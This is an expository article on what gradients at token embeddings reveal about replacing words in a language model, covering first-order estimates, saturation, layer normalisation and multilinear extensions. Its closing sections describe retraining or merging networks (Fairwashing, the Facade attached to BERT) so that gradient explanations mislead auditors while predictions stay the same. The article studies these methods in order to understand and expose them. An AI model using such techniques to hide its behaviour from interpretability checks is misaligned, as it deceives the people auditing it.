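# What a gradient at a token embedding says about changing the text

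## Tokens, embeddings and the scores computed from their gradients

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It computes with vectors (lists of real numbers), so we can use calculus to find a gradient, the rates at which the output would change if one of the input vectors moved slightly. Researchers use these gradients to find out which words in a text affect the model's output, and to guess how the output would differ if a word were replaced. But a writer can only replace one word with another, which moves the vector from one fixed value to another, and no text corresponds to the values in between.

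### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The integer only identifies the token and has no meaning of its own (Boué, 2025, *Deep learning for pedestrians*), so tokens 4000 and 4001 need not be similar.

The model uses the integer to look up a vector, the token embedding, in the embedding table. This table is a matrix $E$ with one row for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers*, the words "thanks for all the" become the integers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model takes the rows of $E$ with those numbers. Training sets the table's entries along with the model's other parameters. The table can be large even in a small model. According to the online tutorial *Chapter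 3 · Embeddings*, the one in Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 248,320 rows and 1,024 columns, and its roughly 254 million numbers make up close to a third of the whole model.

The simplest way for a model to represent word order is to add a second vector, which depends only on position, to each token embedding. Because the two vectors are added, the gradient at the sum equals the gradient at the token embedding. Replacing a token doesn't change the position vector, so we can ignore that vector in what follows.

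### The gradient at a position

The model finally converts its last internal vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. A gradient of the kind used here is taken of a single number, so the researcher has to choose one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) names logits and probabilities as the common choices. Training uses a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that the gradient methods it reviews, from image classifiers onwards, all explain a single number of this kind.

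The gradient of a token's logit and the gradient of its probability can point in different directions at the same embedding, because an edit that raises every logit by the same amount raises that token's logit but leaves its probability unchanged. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested both versions on text classifiers and knew of no earlier measurement of the difference.

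Call the chosen number $f$. For a text of $n$ tokens it is a function of $n$ vectors, $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The gradient at position $i$, written $g_i$, lists the $d$ partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the coordinates of $x_i$, with every other vector held in place. For a very small displacement $\delta$ of that one vector,

$$f(\dots, x_i + \delta, \dots) \approx f(\dots, x_i, \dots) + g_i \cdot \delta .$$

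One backward pass, as in training, computes $g_i$ for every position. The attention layers carry information between positions, so $g_i$ also depends on the surrounding text. The gradient for the word "good" therefore differs from sentence to sentence, even though its embedding is the same.

### One gradient, a score for every token

Looking up a row of the table is the same operation as a matrix multiplication. Represent token $v$ by a one-hot vector $o_v$, which has $|V|$ entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 in the place of $v$. Multiplying $o_v$ by $E$ picks out row $v$:

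$$o_v E = e_v .$$

Nothing in this formula requires the entries of $o$ to be 0 or 1. If they may be any real numbers, then $f$ becomes a differentiable function of $o$ through $x = oE$, and the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the entry for token $w$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_w} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\, E_{wk} = e_w \cdot g .$$

Collecting the entries for all tokens gives $\nabla_o f = E g$, the embedding table times the embedding gradient. Boué derives this term for every position of a sequence at once. He adds that derivations of training normally omit it because the input data do not change during training, but that researchers would keep it for uses such as feature attribution.

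In practice, the software performs the lookup without using one-hot vectors. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that both implementations give the same gradient for the table's entries. It also compares their operation counts, which are on the order of $n|V|d$ for the forward multiplication and $nd$ for the lookup. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a table the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B's, the first method performs about 254 billion multiplications, while the lookup copies about one million numbers. A researcher who wants the one-hot gradient can compute $g$ with the lookup, then multiply by $E$ only at the positions of interest.

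In an invented example with $d = 2$, the embeddings are (2, 1) for "good", (3, 1) for "great" and (−1, 2) for "bad". The text is a film review that contains "good", $f$ is a classifier's logit for a positive review, and the gradient at "good" is $g = (1, -2)$. The entries of $Eg$ are then 0 for "good", 1 for "great" and −5 for "bad".

The identity also limits how much information these scores can contain. In the Qwen model, a single position would receive 248,320 scores, but they all follow from the 1,024 numbers in $g$ and the embedding table, which is the same for every text. Two tokens with nearly equal embeddings must receive nearly equal scores, even if the model's outputs for them differ.

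Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, discuss how to differentiate with respect to a discrete input. Differentiating with respect to the token's integer gives zero, which is useless. One can instead differentiate with respect to the embedding, take a step, and search for a token near the result, but they note that this token is not guaranteed to be the best replacement. They prefer to differentiate with respect to the one-hot vector, which they treat as a distribution over tokens. However, a vector with one half at "good" and one half at "bad" produces the midpoint of the two embeddings, here (0.5, 1.5), so the model runs once on an input that matches no text. Its output there generally differs from the average of its outputs on the two real sentences, which is the expected output when a coin toss picks the word.

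### Three scores and their questions

The simplest score is the length of the gradient, $\|g_i\|$, which measures how sensitive $f$ is to small changes at position $i$. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the usual way to reduce $d$ derivatives to one number per token; some researchers add up the absolute values of the entries and others take the Euclidean length. The Euclidean length is the fastest rate at which $f$ can rise when $x_i$ moves a tiny distance. In the example it is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A step of length one from "good" in the direction of fastest increase, which is that of $g$ itself, ends near (2.45, 0.11), where the table has no token. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that, because a length is never negative, it does not distinguish words that push the prediction up from words that push it down.

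Gradient times input, $g_i \cdot x_i$, has a sign, and researchers use it to estimate how much the present token contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the multiplication by distinguishing local attribution, which describes the response to infinitesimal changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes a feature's marginal effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the distinction and states that a gradient must be multiplied by the input to estimate a change in the function's value. Here the baseline is the zero vector, so $g_i \cdot x_i$ is a first-order estimate of how much $f$ would decrease if zeros replaced the embedding.

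*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a formal argument for the gradient-times-input score. It shows that, for a sufficiently smooth model, any attribution method that satisfies three axioms equals this score plus a remainder. One of the axioms, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. The remainder is zero when the model is linear, but language models are not linear.

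The zero vector is a questionable baseline for text because it usually isn't any token's embedding. The origin of the embedding space is also partly arbitrary. Adding (1, 0) to every row of the example's table and subtracting it before the model's first layer leaves the output and gradients unchanged on every text, but raises gradient times input for "good" from 0 to 1.

The two scores can disagree sharply on real data. Bastings and colleagues show a film review scored with BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentiment. The token "eastwood" receives the highest score in the sentence by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names would find support in the gradient length but not in gradient times input.

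The first-order estimate concerns a specific edit, and its question is what would happen to the output if token $w$ replaced token $v$. It is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{v \to w} = g_i \cdot (e_w - e_v).$$

For "good", the estimate is +1 for a change to "great" and −5 for a change to "bad", although gradient times input gave the same position a score of 0. Moving the origin does not affect the estimate, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. The estimate is the difference between two entries of $Eg$. Within one position the entry for $v$ is constant, so ranking candidates by $e_w \cdot g$ gives the same order. Comparing edits at different positions requires the subtraction. The absolute value of the estimate is at most $\|g_i\|$ times the distance between the two embeddings.

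This form of the score comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018), which represents replacing one character with another as a vector with −1 at the old character's one-hot position and +1 at the new one's, and takes the directional derivative of the loss along that vector. *HotFlip* mainly uses a news classifier that reads characters, but a shorter experiment applies the same derivative to whole words.

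The estimate approximates the true replacement effect, which is the change in $f$ when the edited text runs through the model. Trying every single-token replacement in a 1,000-token text with Qwen3.5-0.8B's vocabulary would take about 248 million forward passes, while one forward and one backward pass provide estimates for all of them. However, the error in these estimates can be large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates that a gradient can be zero where the function has flattened out, even though the output at a distant point is quite different.

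### Two senses of "off-manifold"

Machine-learning researchers often assume that realistic inputs, such as photographs, lie on a thin curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible input vectors. An off-manifold direction leads away from that surface. For text, the term has a strict sense and a loose one, and an argument that is valid for one may not be valid for the other.

Strictly, the inputs allowed at one position are the rows of the embedding table, a finite set of isolated points. This set has no tangent directions, so a move in any direction leaves it immediately. Even the straight line from "good" to "great" is outside the set until it reaches "great". So leaving the set, in this strict sense, does not distinguish trustworthy directions from untrustworthy ones.

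The loose sense treats the tokens as samples from a smooth surface. Some directions then run along the surface and others point away from it, and one might reasonably trust the gradient's component along the surface more than the rest. This assumes that the tokens lie on something like a surface, and only measurements of the embedding table can show whether they do.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, raise a related doubt about integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline vector to the token embedding. Points on that line can lie far from every word embedding, and since the model was trained on word embeddings, they question whether its gradients at such points are faithful to its behaviour. They measure the problem by the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word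 embedding. This requires only the finite set of word embeddings, not a surface, and it measures how far a point is from that set rather than only whether it belongs to it. Sanyal and Ren construct paths that stay closer to real words. For one sentiment classifier, these paths reduce the average distance from 0.344 to about 0.23, but not to zero, so they still pass through vectors that are not token embeddings.

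### The function between the tokens

The network can also process vectors that are not token embeddings. Given the midpoint of the embeddings of "good" and "bad", it still returns logits, because the layers above the embedding table only do arithmetic on their inputs. The network therefore computes a continuous extension of the model's behaviour on text, which is a function defined for all input vectors that agrees with the model's outputs whenever the vectors are token embeddings. Many other functions also agree with those outputs, and one of them could rise where this one falls. The gradient is a property of the extension, so it can't be determined from the model's outputs on text alone, even with the outputs for every possible text.

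A derivative is the limit of the ratio between a change in output and a change in input as the change in input shrinks to zero. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, because the smallest possible edit to a token replaces it with the nearest other token. The gradient may still be useful for predicting the effect of real replacements, which anyone can check by running the edited text. Or it may describe only how this particular network behaves at points around the token's embedding that correspond to no text.

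## Theory: when a gradient can predict the effect of replacing a token

To compare the first-order estimate with the true replacement effect, we can follow the network's output along the straight segment from the old embedding to the new one. Write $\delta = e_w - e_v$ for the jump from token $v$ to token $w$, let $t$ run from 0 to 1, and define

$$\phi(t) = f(\dots, e_v + t\delta, \dots),$$

with the rest of the text held fixed. Then $\phi(0)$ is the output on the original text and $\phi(1)$ is the output on the edited text.

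By the chain rule, the slope of this function is $\phi'(t) = g(t) \cdot \delta$, where $g(t)$ is the gradient at the point reached. At $t = 0$ the slope is the first-order estimate. The true replacement effect is the sum of all the slopes along the way:

$$\phi(1) - \phi(0) = \int_0^1 \phi'(t)\, dt .$$

So the true effect is the average slope over the segment, while the estimate is the slope at one end. The two are equal if the slope is constant, and otherwise only by coincidence.

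### Taylor's formula on the segment

The slope itself changes at the rate $\phi''(t) = \delta^\top H(t)\, \delta$, where $H(t)$ is the Hessian matrix of second derivatives at the point reached. Integrating by parts gives

$$\phi(1) - \phi(0) = \phi'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\, \phi''(t)\, dt .$$

The factor $1-t$ appears because a change of slope near the start affects more of the remaining path than one near the end. If the curvature kept its starting value, the integral would equal half of that value. Calling the rest the remainder $R$, we get Taylor's formula:

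$$\underbrace{\phi(1) - \phi(0)}_{\text{true effect}} = \underbrace{g \cdot \delta}_{\text{first-order estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta}_{\text{curvature term}} + R .$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this formula to attribution patching, which estimates to first order the effect of replacing an internal vector with its value from another input. The algebra is the same for a token embedding. To bound the remainder, they assume that the Hessian changes along the segment by at most a constant $L_3$ times the distance moved. The integral of $t(1-t)$ from 0 to 1 is one sixth, so $|R| \le L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / 6$. They state that the standard parts of a transformer are smooth enough to satisfy this assumption, including the softmax, the GELU and SiLU activation functions, and normalisation wherever its input has nonzero variance.

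The older ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not smooth. A network that consists only of ReLUs and matrix multiplications is piecewise linear, so its curvature is zero at almost every point. All of the estimate's error comes from the boundaries between pieces, where the gradient jumps, so zero curvature at a token's embedding is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

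### Why the writer cannot take a smaller step

Let $r$ be the distance between the two embeddings and $u$ the direction from one to the other, so that $\delta = ru$. The first-order estimate is $r\,(g \cdot u)$, the curvature term is $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2\,(u^\top H u)$, and the bound on the remainder is $\tfrac{1}{6} L_3 r^3$. Halving $r$ halves the estimate but divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. Gradients therefore work well for small changes because, unless $g \cdot u$ is zero, the first-order estimate is much larger than the other two terms once $r$ is small enough, however strongly the function curves.

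When a linear approximation is too crude, one can usually take a smaller step. Training allows this because its steps can be as short as needed, but replacing a token moves the embedding at least as far as the nearest other token's embedding. A researcher can consider only close neighbours, but these may not be the replacements of interest, and even the closest may be too far away for the approximation to be accurate.

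How far is too far depends on the curvature. The curvature term is as large as the first-order estimate when

$$r = \frac{2\,|g \cdot u|}{|u^\top H u|} .$$

If the remainder is small, the estimate is good for jumps much shorter than this length. The length differs between directions and between texts, because $g$ and $H$ depend on the surrounding words. We therefore can't judge the estimate from distances in the embedding table alone. If we multiplied every row of the table by 10 and divided by 10 before the first layer, the model's outputs would stay the same on all texts. The distances would be ten times larger, the gradient ten times smaller and the Hessian a hundred times smaller, so every term of Taylor's formula would keep its value.

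### Saturation

Suppose that a classifier's probability for a positive review follows the curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-12(t - 0.5)}}$$

as the embedding moves from "bad" to "good". The probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, so the true replacement effect is 0.995. But the slope at the start is only 0.030, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the word hardly matters. The function is saturated at both ends, meaning that it has flattened out near its limits of 0 and 1. About 91 per cent of the change takes place in the middle half of the segment, away from both tokens.

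Adding the curvature term improves the estimate only to 0.21. Adding the third-order term brings it to 0.91, which looks accurate, but the fourth brings it to 2.96, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1. The Taylor series of this function around $t = 0$ converges only for $t$ below about 0.56, so further terms can't help. Zhang and Wang found a milder form of the problem in one language-model task, where adding the curvature term increased the error.

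In this example a different choice of output removes the difficulty. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $12(t - 0.5)$. They are linear in $t$, so both the slope and the change are exactly 12. For a classifier with two classes, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two logits. The training loss for the positive class, $-\log p$, behaves differently again:

| Output | At "bad" | At "good" | First-order estimate | True effect |
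|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| Log-odds | −6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Loss | 6.002 | 0.002 | −11.97 | −6 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same edit, but the estimate is about 33 times too small for the probability, exact for the log-odds and twice the actual change for the loss. A researcher who wants the probability can use the gradient to estimate the new log-odds, 6, and convert that to a probability of 0.9975. However, the log-odds are linear here only by construction. In a real network they also depend on non-linear steps inside the model, which remain whichever output the researcher chooses.

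Attention layers contain such a step. At each position, an attention layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position it can draw on. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that sum to one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of the dot product, which is the curve in our example. They compared attribution patching with real replacements of internal vectors in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The gradient greatly underestimated the importance of some components, including many queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights substantially.

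Their remedy, which resembles the conversion from log-odds to probability, is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes. The method is harder to apply to a token embedding because the embedding influences queries and keys in many layers, so there is no single softmax to recompute.

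Kramár and colleagues also describe how a gradient estimate can fail even when the network is only slightly non-linear. A vector can affect the output directly and through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but an indirect effect of −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

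### A slope without a change

Saturation makes an estimate too small, but an estimate can also be too large. The function $\phi(t) = 4t(1-t)$ starts at 0, rises to 1 at the midpoint and returns to 0. Its slope at the start gives an estimate of 4, while the true replacement effect is 0. If we subtract $0.5t$, the estimate is 3.5 and the true effect is −0.5, so the estimate also has the wrong sign.

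Here the curvature term corrects the error completely, because a quadratic function has no remainder beyond that term. The second derivative is −8 and half of it is −4, so the corrected prediction is 4 − 4 = 0. Averaging the slopes at the two ends, 4 and −4, also gives 0. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) states that this average is exact for every quadratic function.

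Wang and Bui (2026) explain the two estimates geometrically in *Beyond ReinMax*. The true effect is the area under the curve of slopes. The first-order estimate approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at the start, and averaging the slopes at the two ends approximates it with a trapezoid. Wang and Bui study how to train networks that choose between discrete options, so they too want to predict the effect of jumps between one-hot vectors. They trained image models on handwritten digits with different weights on the two slopes, and roughly equal weights gave the best result.

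But the trapezoid rule does not help with the saturated probability, whose slope is 0.030 at both ends. Simpson's rule, which also uses the slope at the midpoint, would give 2.01, about twice the true effect. Wang and Bui also object to Simpson's rule in principle, because the function should only receive one-hot vectors and the midpoint is not one.

Another approach divides the segment into short steps and adds up a first-order estimate for each. For the saturated probability, two steps give 1.51, four give 1.03 and ten give 0.994. In *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) derive integrated gradients this way. If the segment ends at the zero vector, a single step gives gradient times input. In their experiments on text classifiers, more steps made the scores more accurate, and the improvement was greater for BERT than for an older recurrent network. They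 take this difference as a sign that BERT's function is less smooth.

These refinements take more computation than directly measuring the effect of a single replacement. Finding the slope at the far end requires running the model on the edited text, which already gives the true effect. Taking ten short steps requires ten forward and backward passes, nearly all of them on vectors that don't correspond to any token, while one forward pass on the edited text would give the exact answer. Such methods are useful for dividing a known change among many words, but only the plain first-order estimate covers the whole vocabulary at once.

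### The average output and the output at the average

All these errors arise because the network's output is not linear between two embeddings. Another continuous extension of the same model is linear between tokens, and its slopes equal the true replacement effects.

Suppose that a random draw decides the token at one position, as the coin toss did for "good" and "bad", but now with probability $\pi_w$ for token $w$. The average output and the output on the averaged embedding are

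$$F(\pi) = \sum_w \pi_w\, f(e_w), \qquad N(\pi) = f\Big(\sum_w \pi_w\, e_w\Big).$$

If one token has probability 1, both formulas give the model's output on real text. When a probability $t$ moves from token $v$ to token $w$, the average output is $F = (1-t)\,\phi(0) + t\,\phi(1)$. This is a straight line in $t$, and its slope is the true effect of replacing $v$ with $w$. The output on the averaged embedding is $N = \phi(t)$, and its slope at $t = 0$ is the first-order estimate of that effect.

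For $\phi(t) = 4t(1-t)$, both texts have output 0, so the average output at the midpoint is 0, but the network's output on the averaged embedding is 1. For the saturated probability, both extensions equal 0.5 at the midpoint, but the average output has slope 0.995 there and the network's output has slope 3. The two extensions can therefore agree at a point and still have different gradients there.

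The average output can't, in general, be a function of the averaged embedding. Suppose a third token lies halfway between $v$ and $w$ in the last example with $\phi(t) = 4t(1-t)$. Text with that token has output 1. An equal mixture of $v$ and $w$ has the same averaged embedding, but its average output is 0. The network receives only the embedding, so it can't distinguish the mixture from the third token.

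The same construction works for several positions at once, and game theorists have studied it for decades. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, considered games in which each player either joins a coalition or stays out. He extended the value of a coalition to a function on a cube, which is linear in each variable and matches the game at the corners. In our setting, each player is a possible edit to the text. Let $c(S)$ be the model's output after making the set of edits $S$, and let each edit $j$ occur independently with probability $p_j$. The multilinear extension is the expected output:

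$$F(p) = \sum_{S} c(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j).$$

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves that $F$ is the only multilinear function with the given values at the corners. The model's outputs on text therefore completely determine $F$ and its gradient, but the network could compute many different functions between the tokens and still give the same outputs on text. For positions with more than two possible tokens, the closer match is the multilinear extension that Jones and Wilson define in *Multilinear extensions and values for multichoice games* (2010), where players can have more than two options.

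Being linear in each position is not the same as being linear in all of them together. Take a sentiment score of 2 for "very good", −2 for "not good", −2 for "very bad" and 1 for "not bad". Each single edit to "very good" changes the score by −4. Making both edits changes it by −1, although the two single effects add up to −8. If $p$ is the probability of changing "very" to "not" and $q$ that of changing "good" to "bad", then

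$$F = 2 - 4p - 4q + 7pq .$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $-4 + 7q$. It is −4 when the second word is "good" ($q = 0$), 3 when it is "bad" ($q = 1$), and −0.5 when a fair coin chooses between them ($q = 0.5$). *Learning Neural Set Functions Under the Optimal Subset Oracle* (2022) derives the general identity that the slope equals the difference in the function's value with and without an element, averaged over the other random choices. If the rest of the text is fixed, the slope is the exact effect of one replacement, but it does not predict the effect of several simultaneous replacements.

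Owen's theorem shows that integrating these slopes along the line where all probabilities are equal gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among players by averaging what each adds over every order of joining. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula. In the sentiment example, integrating $-4 + 7t$ from 0 to 1 gives −0.5 for each edit, and the two values add up to the true joint effect of −1.

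The obstacle to using $F$ is its cost. The exact slopes at a single position require one run of the model for every candidate token, and with uncertainty at several positions the number of texts grows exponentially. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, study how networks that make random discrete choices avoid this cost during training. If parameters $\theta$ determine the probabilities, the exact gradient of the average output is

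$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = \sum_w \sum_v \pi_v\, \big[f(o_w) - f(o_v)\big]\, \frac{d\pi_w}{d\theta},$$

where $o_v$ and $o_w$ are one-hot vectors. Each bracket contains a true replacement effect. A popular shortcut, the Straight-Through estimator, instead differentiates the network as if the random choice were the identity function. Liu and colleagues prove that its expected value is the same double sum with a first-order estimate in place of each bracket. The network's gradient thus approximates the slopes of the average output, and Taylor's formula gives its error, term by term.

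### Layer normalisation and gradient times input

One part of the transformer makes gradient times input fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the particular text. Layer normalisation subtracts from a vector $z$ the mean $\bar z$ of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \bar z}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z) + \varepsilon}} .$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, multiplying $z$ by any positive number doesn't change the result. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39).

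BERT adds the token embedding, a position vector and a vector that indicates the text segment, and immediately normalises the sum $z$. No other part of the network receives $z$ in its original form. The output $f(cz)$ is therefore the same for every positive $c$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ that derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dc} f(cz)\Big|_{c=1} = g \cdot z = 0 .$$

So the gradient times the whole input vector is about zero at every position, whether the token is "terrible" or "the". *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact relation when $\varepsilon$ is included. The score before normalisation equals the score after normalisation times $\varepsilon / (\mathrm{Var}(z) + \varepsilon)$. With a variance of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this factor is about 0.001.

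This is an extreme case of saturation. Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking $z$ to zero. With the same numbers, the normalised vector keeps more than half of its length until $z$ has shrunk by about 98 per cent, so nearly all the change happens at the end of the path. The score for the token embedding alone can be nonzero, but the scores of the three added vectors sum to about zero. The token's score is therefore roughly the negative of the combined score for position and segment, which makes it hard to interpret as the importance of the word.

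The first-order estimate of a replacement does not have this problem. The gradient has no component along $z$, so any part of the jump that only lengthens or shortens $z$ adds nothing to the estimate, while the rest still contributes. Leaving that part out is correct, because changing only the length of $z$ does not affect the output.

In GPT-2 and most later language models, the result does not hold exactly. These models give each layer a normalised copy of the vector and add the layer's output to the unnormalised original. In a model with one such layer, the sum is $z + a$, where $a$ is the layer's output. Doubling $z$ does not change the normalised copy, so $a$ stays the same, but the sum becomes $2z + a$, which generally points in a new direction. The final normalisation removes the length of the sum but preserves its direction, so the output can change. If $h$ is the gradient at the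 sum, then $h \cdot (z + a) = 0$, and gradient times input is $h \cdot z = -h \cdot a$. This is usually not zero, but it is still a poor measure of the word's importance, because it equals the negative of the layer's own score, $h \cdot a$.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the denominator of each normalisation, and also the attention weights, as constants when computing the scores. They tested this on film reviews by starting from a sentence of placeholder tokens and restoring the original words in order of their scores. The average probability of the correct class as the words returned was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input and 0.907 when only the denominators were held constant. Holding the attention weights constant too raised it to 0.908. The modified scores are therefore better at ranking words. But the modified gradient is no longer the derivative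 of the model's output, so it would give the wrong prediction for a replacement even if the two embeddings were arbitrarily close.

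## Theory and constructed models: why behaviour on text does not fix the gradient

Taylor's formula gives the error of the first-order estimate for one continuous extension, but many other extensions give the same outputs on text. We can see how much their gradients can differ by altering a function around a single embedding.

### A bump around one embedding

Choose a radius $\rho$ smaller than the distance from $e_v$ to the nearest other token. Define a bump that equals 1 at $e_v$ and falls to 0 at distance $\rho$:

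$$\beta(x) = \begin{cases} \left(1 - \|x - e_v\|^2/\rho^2\right)^3 & \text{if } \|x - e_v\| < \rho, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For any vector $a$, add the following term to the model's function at this position:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \beta(x)\; a \cdot (x - e_v).$$

At $e_v$ the new term is zero because $x - e_v$ is zero, and at every other token it is zero because the bump is. The two functions therefore give the same output on every text. By the product rule, the gradient of the new term is

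$$\beta(x)\, a + \big(a \cdot (x - e_v)\big)\, \nabla \beta(x),$$

which equals $a$ at $e_v$. The gradient there changes from $g$ to $g + a$, and we can give it any value $h$ by choosing $a = h - g$.

In the film-review example, the gradient at "good" was (1, −2), and the nearest other token, "great", is at distance 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $a = (-2, 4)$, the gradient becomes (−1, 2). The first-order estimate changes from +1 to −1 for "great" and from −5 to +5 for "bad", although the classifier gives every review the same logit as before.

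The new term changes the output by at most 0.53 at any point. Dividing the radius by ten, to 0.05, would reduce this to 0.053 with the same effect on the gradient, but it would also multiply the term's largest second derivative by ten. At "good" itself, however, the term's second derivatives are zero, so a researcher who computed the Hessian only at that token would not notice the change.

We can do the same for whole texts by joining all the embeddings of a text into one long vector. Two different texts of the same length are at least as far apart as the two closest token embeddings, so we can put a separate bump around each text. We can then give each text any gradient without changing the output on any text.

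### Networks retrained to show a chosen gradient

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, make a related argument for data that lie on a surface. In the simplest case the surface is flat, so every data point satisfies $\hat w \cdot x = b$ for a fixed vector $\hat w$ and number $b$. The term $\lambda(\hat w \cdot x - b)$ is zero on all the data, so adding it to a classifier changes no output there but adds $\lambda \hat w$ to the gradient. Since the term is linear, it adds no curvature.

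Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, with weight 0.9, and income, with weight 0.1. The gradient equals these weights, so it reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Tax minus 0.4 times income is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can subtract 1,000 times this difference from the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now seems negligible.

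Anders and colleagues extend the argument to curved surfaces. They prove that the outputs on a surface of dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $D$ determine only the $k$ slopes along the surface, and that the other $D - k$ can take any values. With suitably scaled gradients, the mean squared difference from a target gradient can be as low as $k/D$. The proof adds the desired slopes separately on small patches of the surface and blends the patches smoothly. A finite set of tokens has dimension zero, so all the slopes are free, as in the bump construction.

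They also produced such networks by fine-tuning copies of image classifiers on a loss with two parts. One part penalised differences between the copy's outputs and the original's, and the other penalised differences between the copy's explanation (for example its gradient, drawn as an image) and a picture of the number 42. On test images, the explanations came to resemble the picture, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. For the copies trained to show a false gradient, accuracy fell from 98.97 to 98.84 per cent on handwritten digits, from 94.72 to 94.58 on pictures of clothing, and from 92.47 to 91.77 on CIFAR10's colour photographs. Retraining, unlike the bump, preserved the outputs only approximately.

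Anders and colleagues tested whether the false explanations came from directions off the data surface by estimating the directions along the surface at each image and removing the rest of the gradient. The explanations of the original and retrained networks then looked much alike, and Anders and colleagues propose this projection as a remedy. For a finite set of tokens, the projection would remove the whole gradient, so it could help only if statistical tests showed that the tokens lie close to a smooth surface.

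This freedom can also cause problems when researchers aren't trying to mislead anyone. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) tried to make several image classifiers rely on different features by encouraging their gradients to be perpendicular. They point out that the classifiers could meet this requirement through off-manifold components alone and still make identical predictions on every natural image. They therefore penalised those components, which typically had no effect on accuracy on test data like the training data.

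### A text classifier with misleading gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did something similar with language. They trained a small transformer, called a Facade, to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes while having large gradients at chosen words. One version targeted the first word of the text, and the other targeted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). They then added the Facade's outputs to those of a BERT classifier. BERT determines the combined model's predictions because the Facade's outputs are almost uniform, but the Facade dominates the combined model's gradient.

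The two networks can run as one model, in which each token's embedding is its BERT embedding followed by its Facade embedding, and the weight matrices keep the two parts separate. This merged model has the same size and format as BERT-large, a larger standard version of BERT. The method therefore changes the embedding table as well as the layers above it, whereas the bump leaves the table unchanged.

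With the first-word Facade, accuracy went from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent on film-review sentiment and from 90.7 to 90.5 per cent on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In question answering, the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 77.0 per cent with the first-word Facade but fell to 73.4 per cent with the stop-word Facade. Wang and colleagues also found that the merged and original models made the same prediction on 99 per cent of the reviews and 98 per cent of the inference examples.

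They then computed the absolute value of gradient times input, integrated gradients with the zero vector as baseline, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. The table gives the percentage of examples in which the first word scored highest, before and after the merger.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
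|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Language inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
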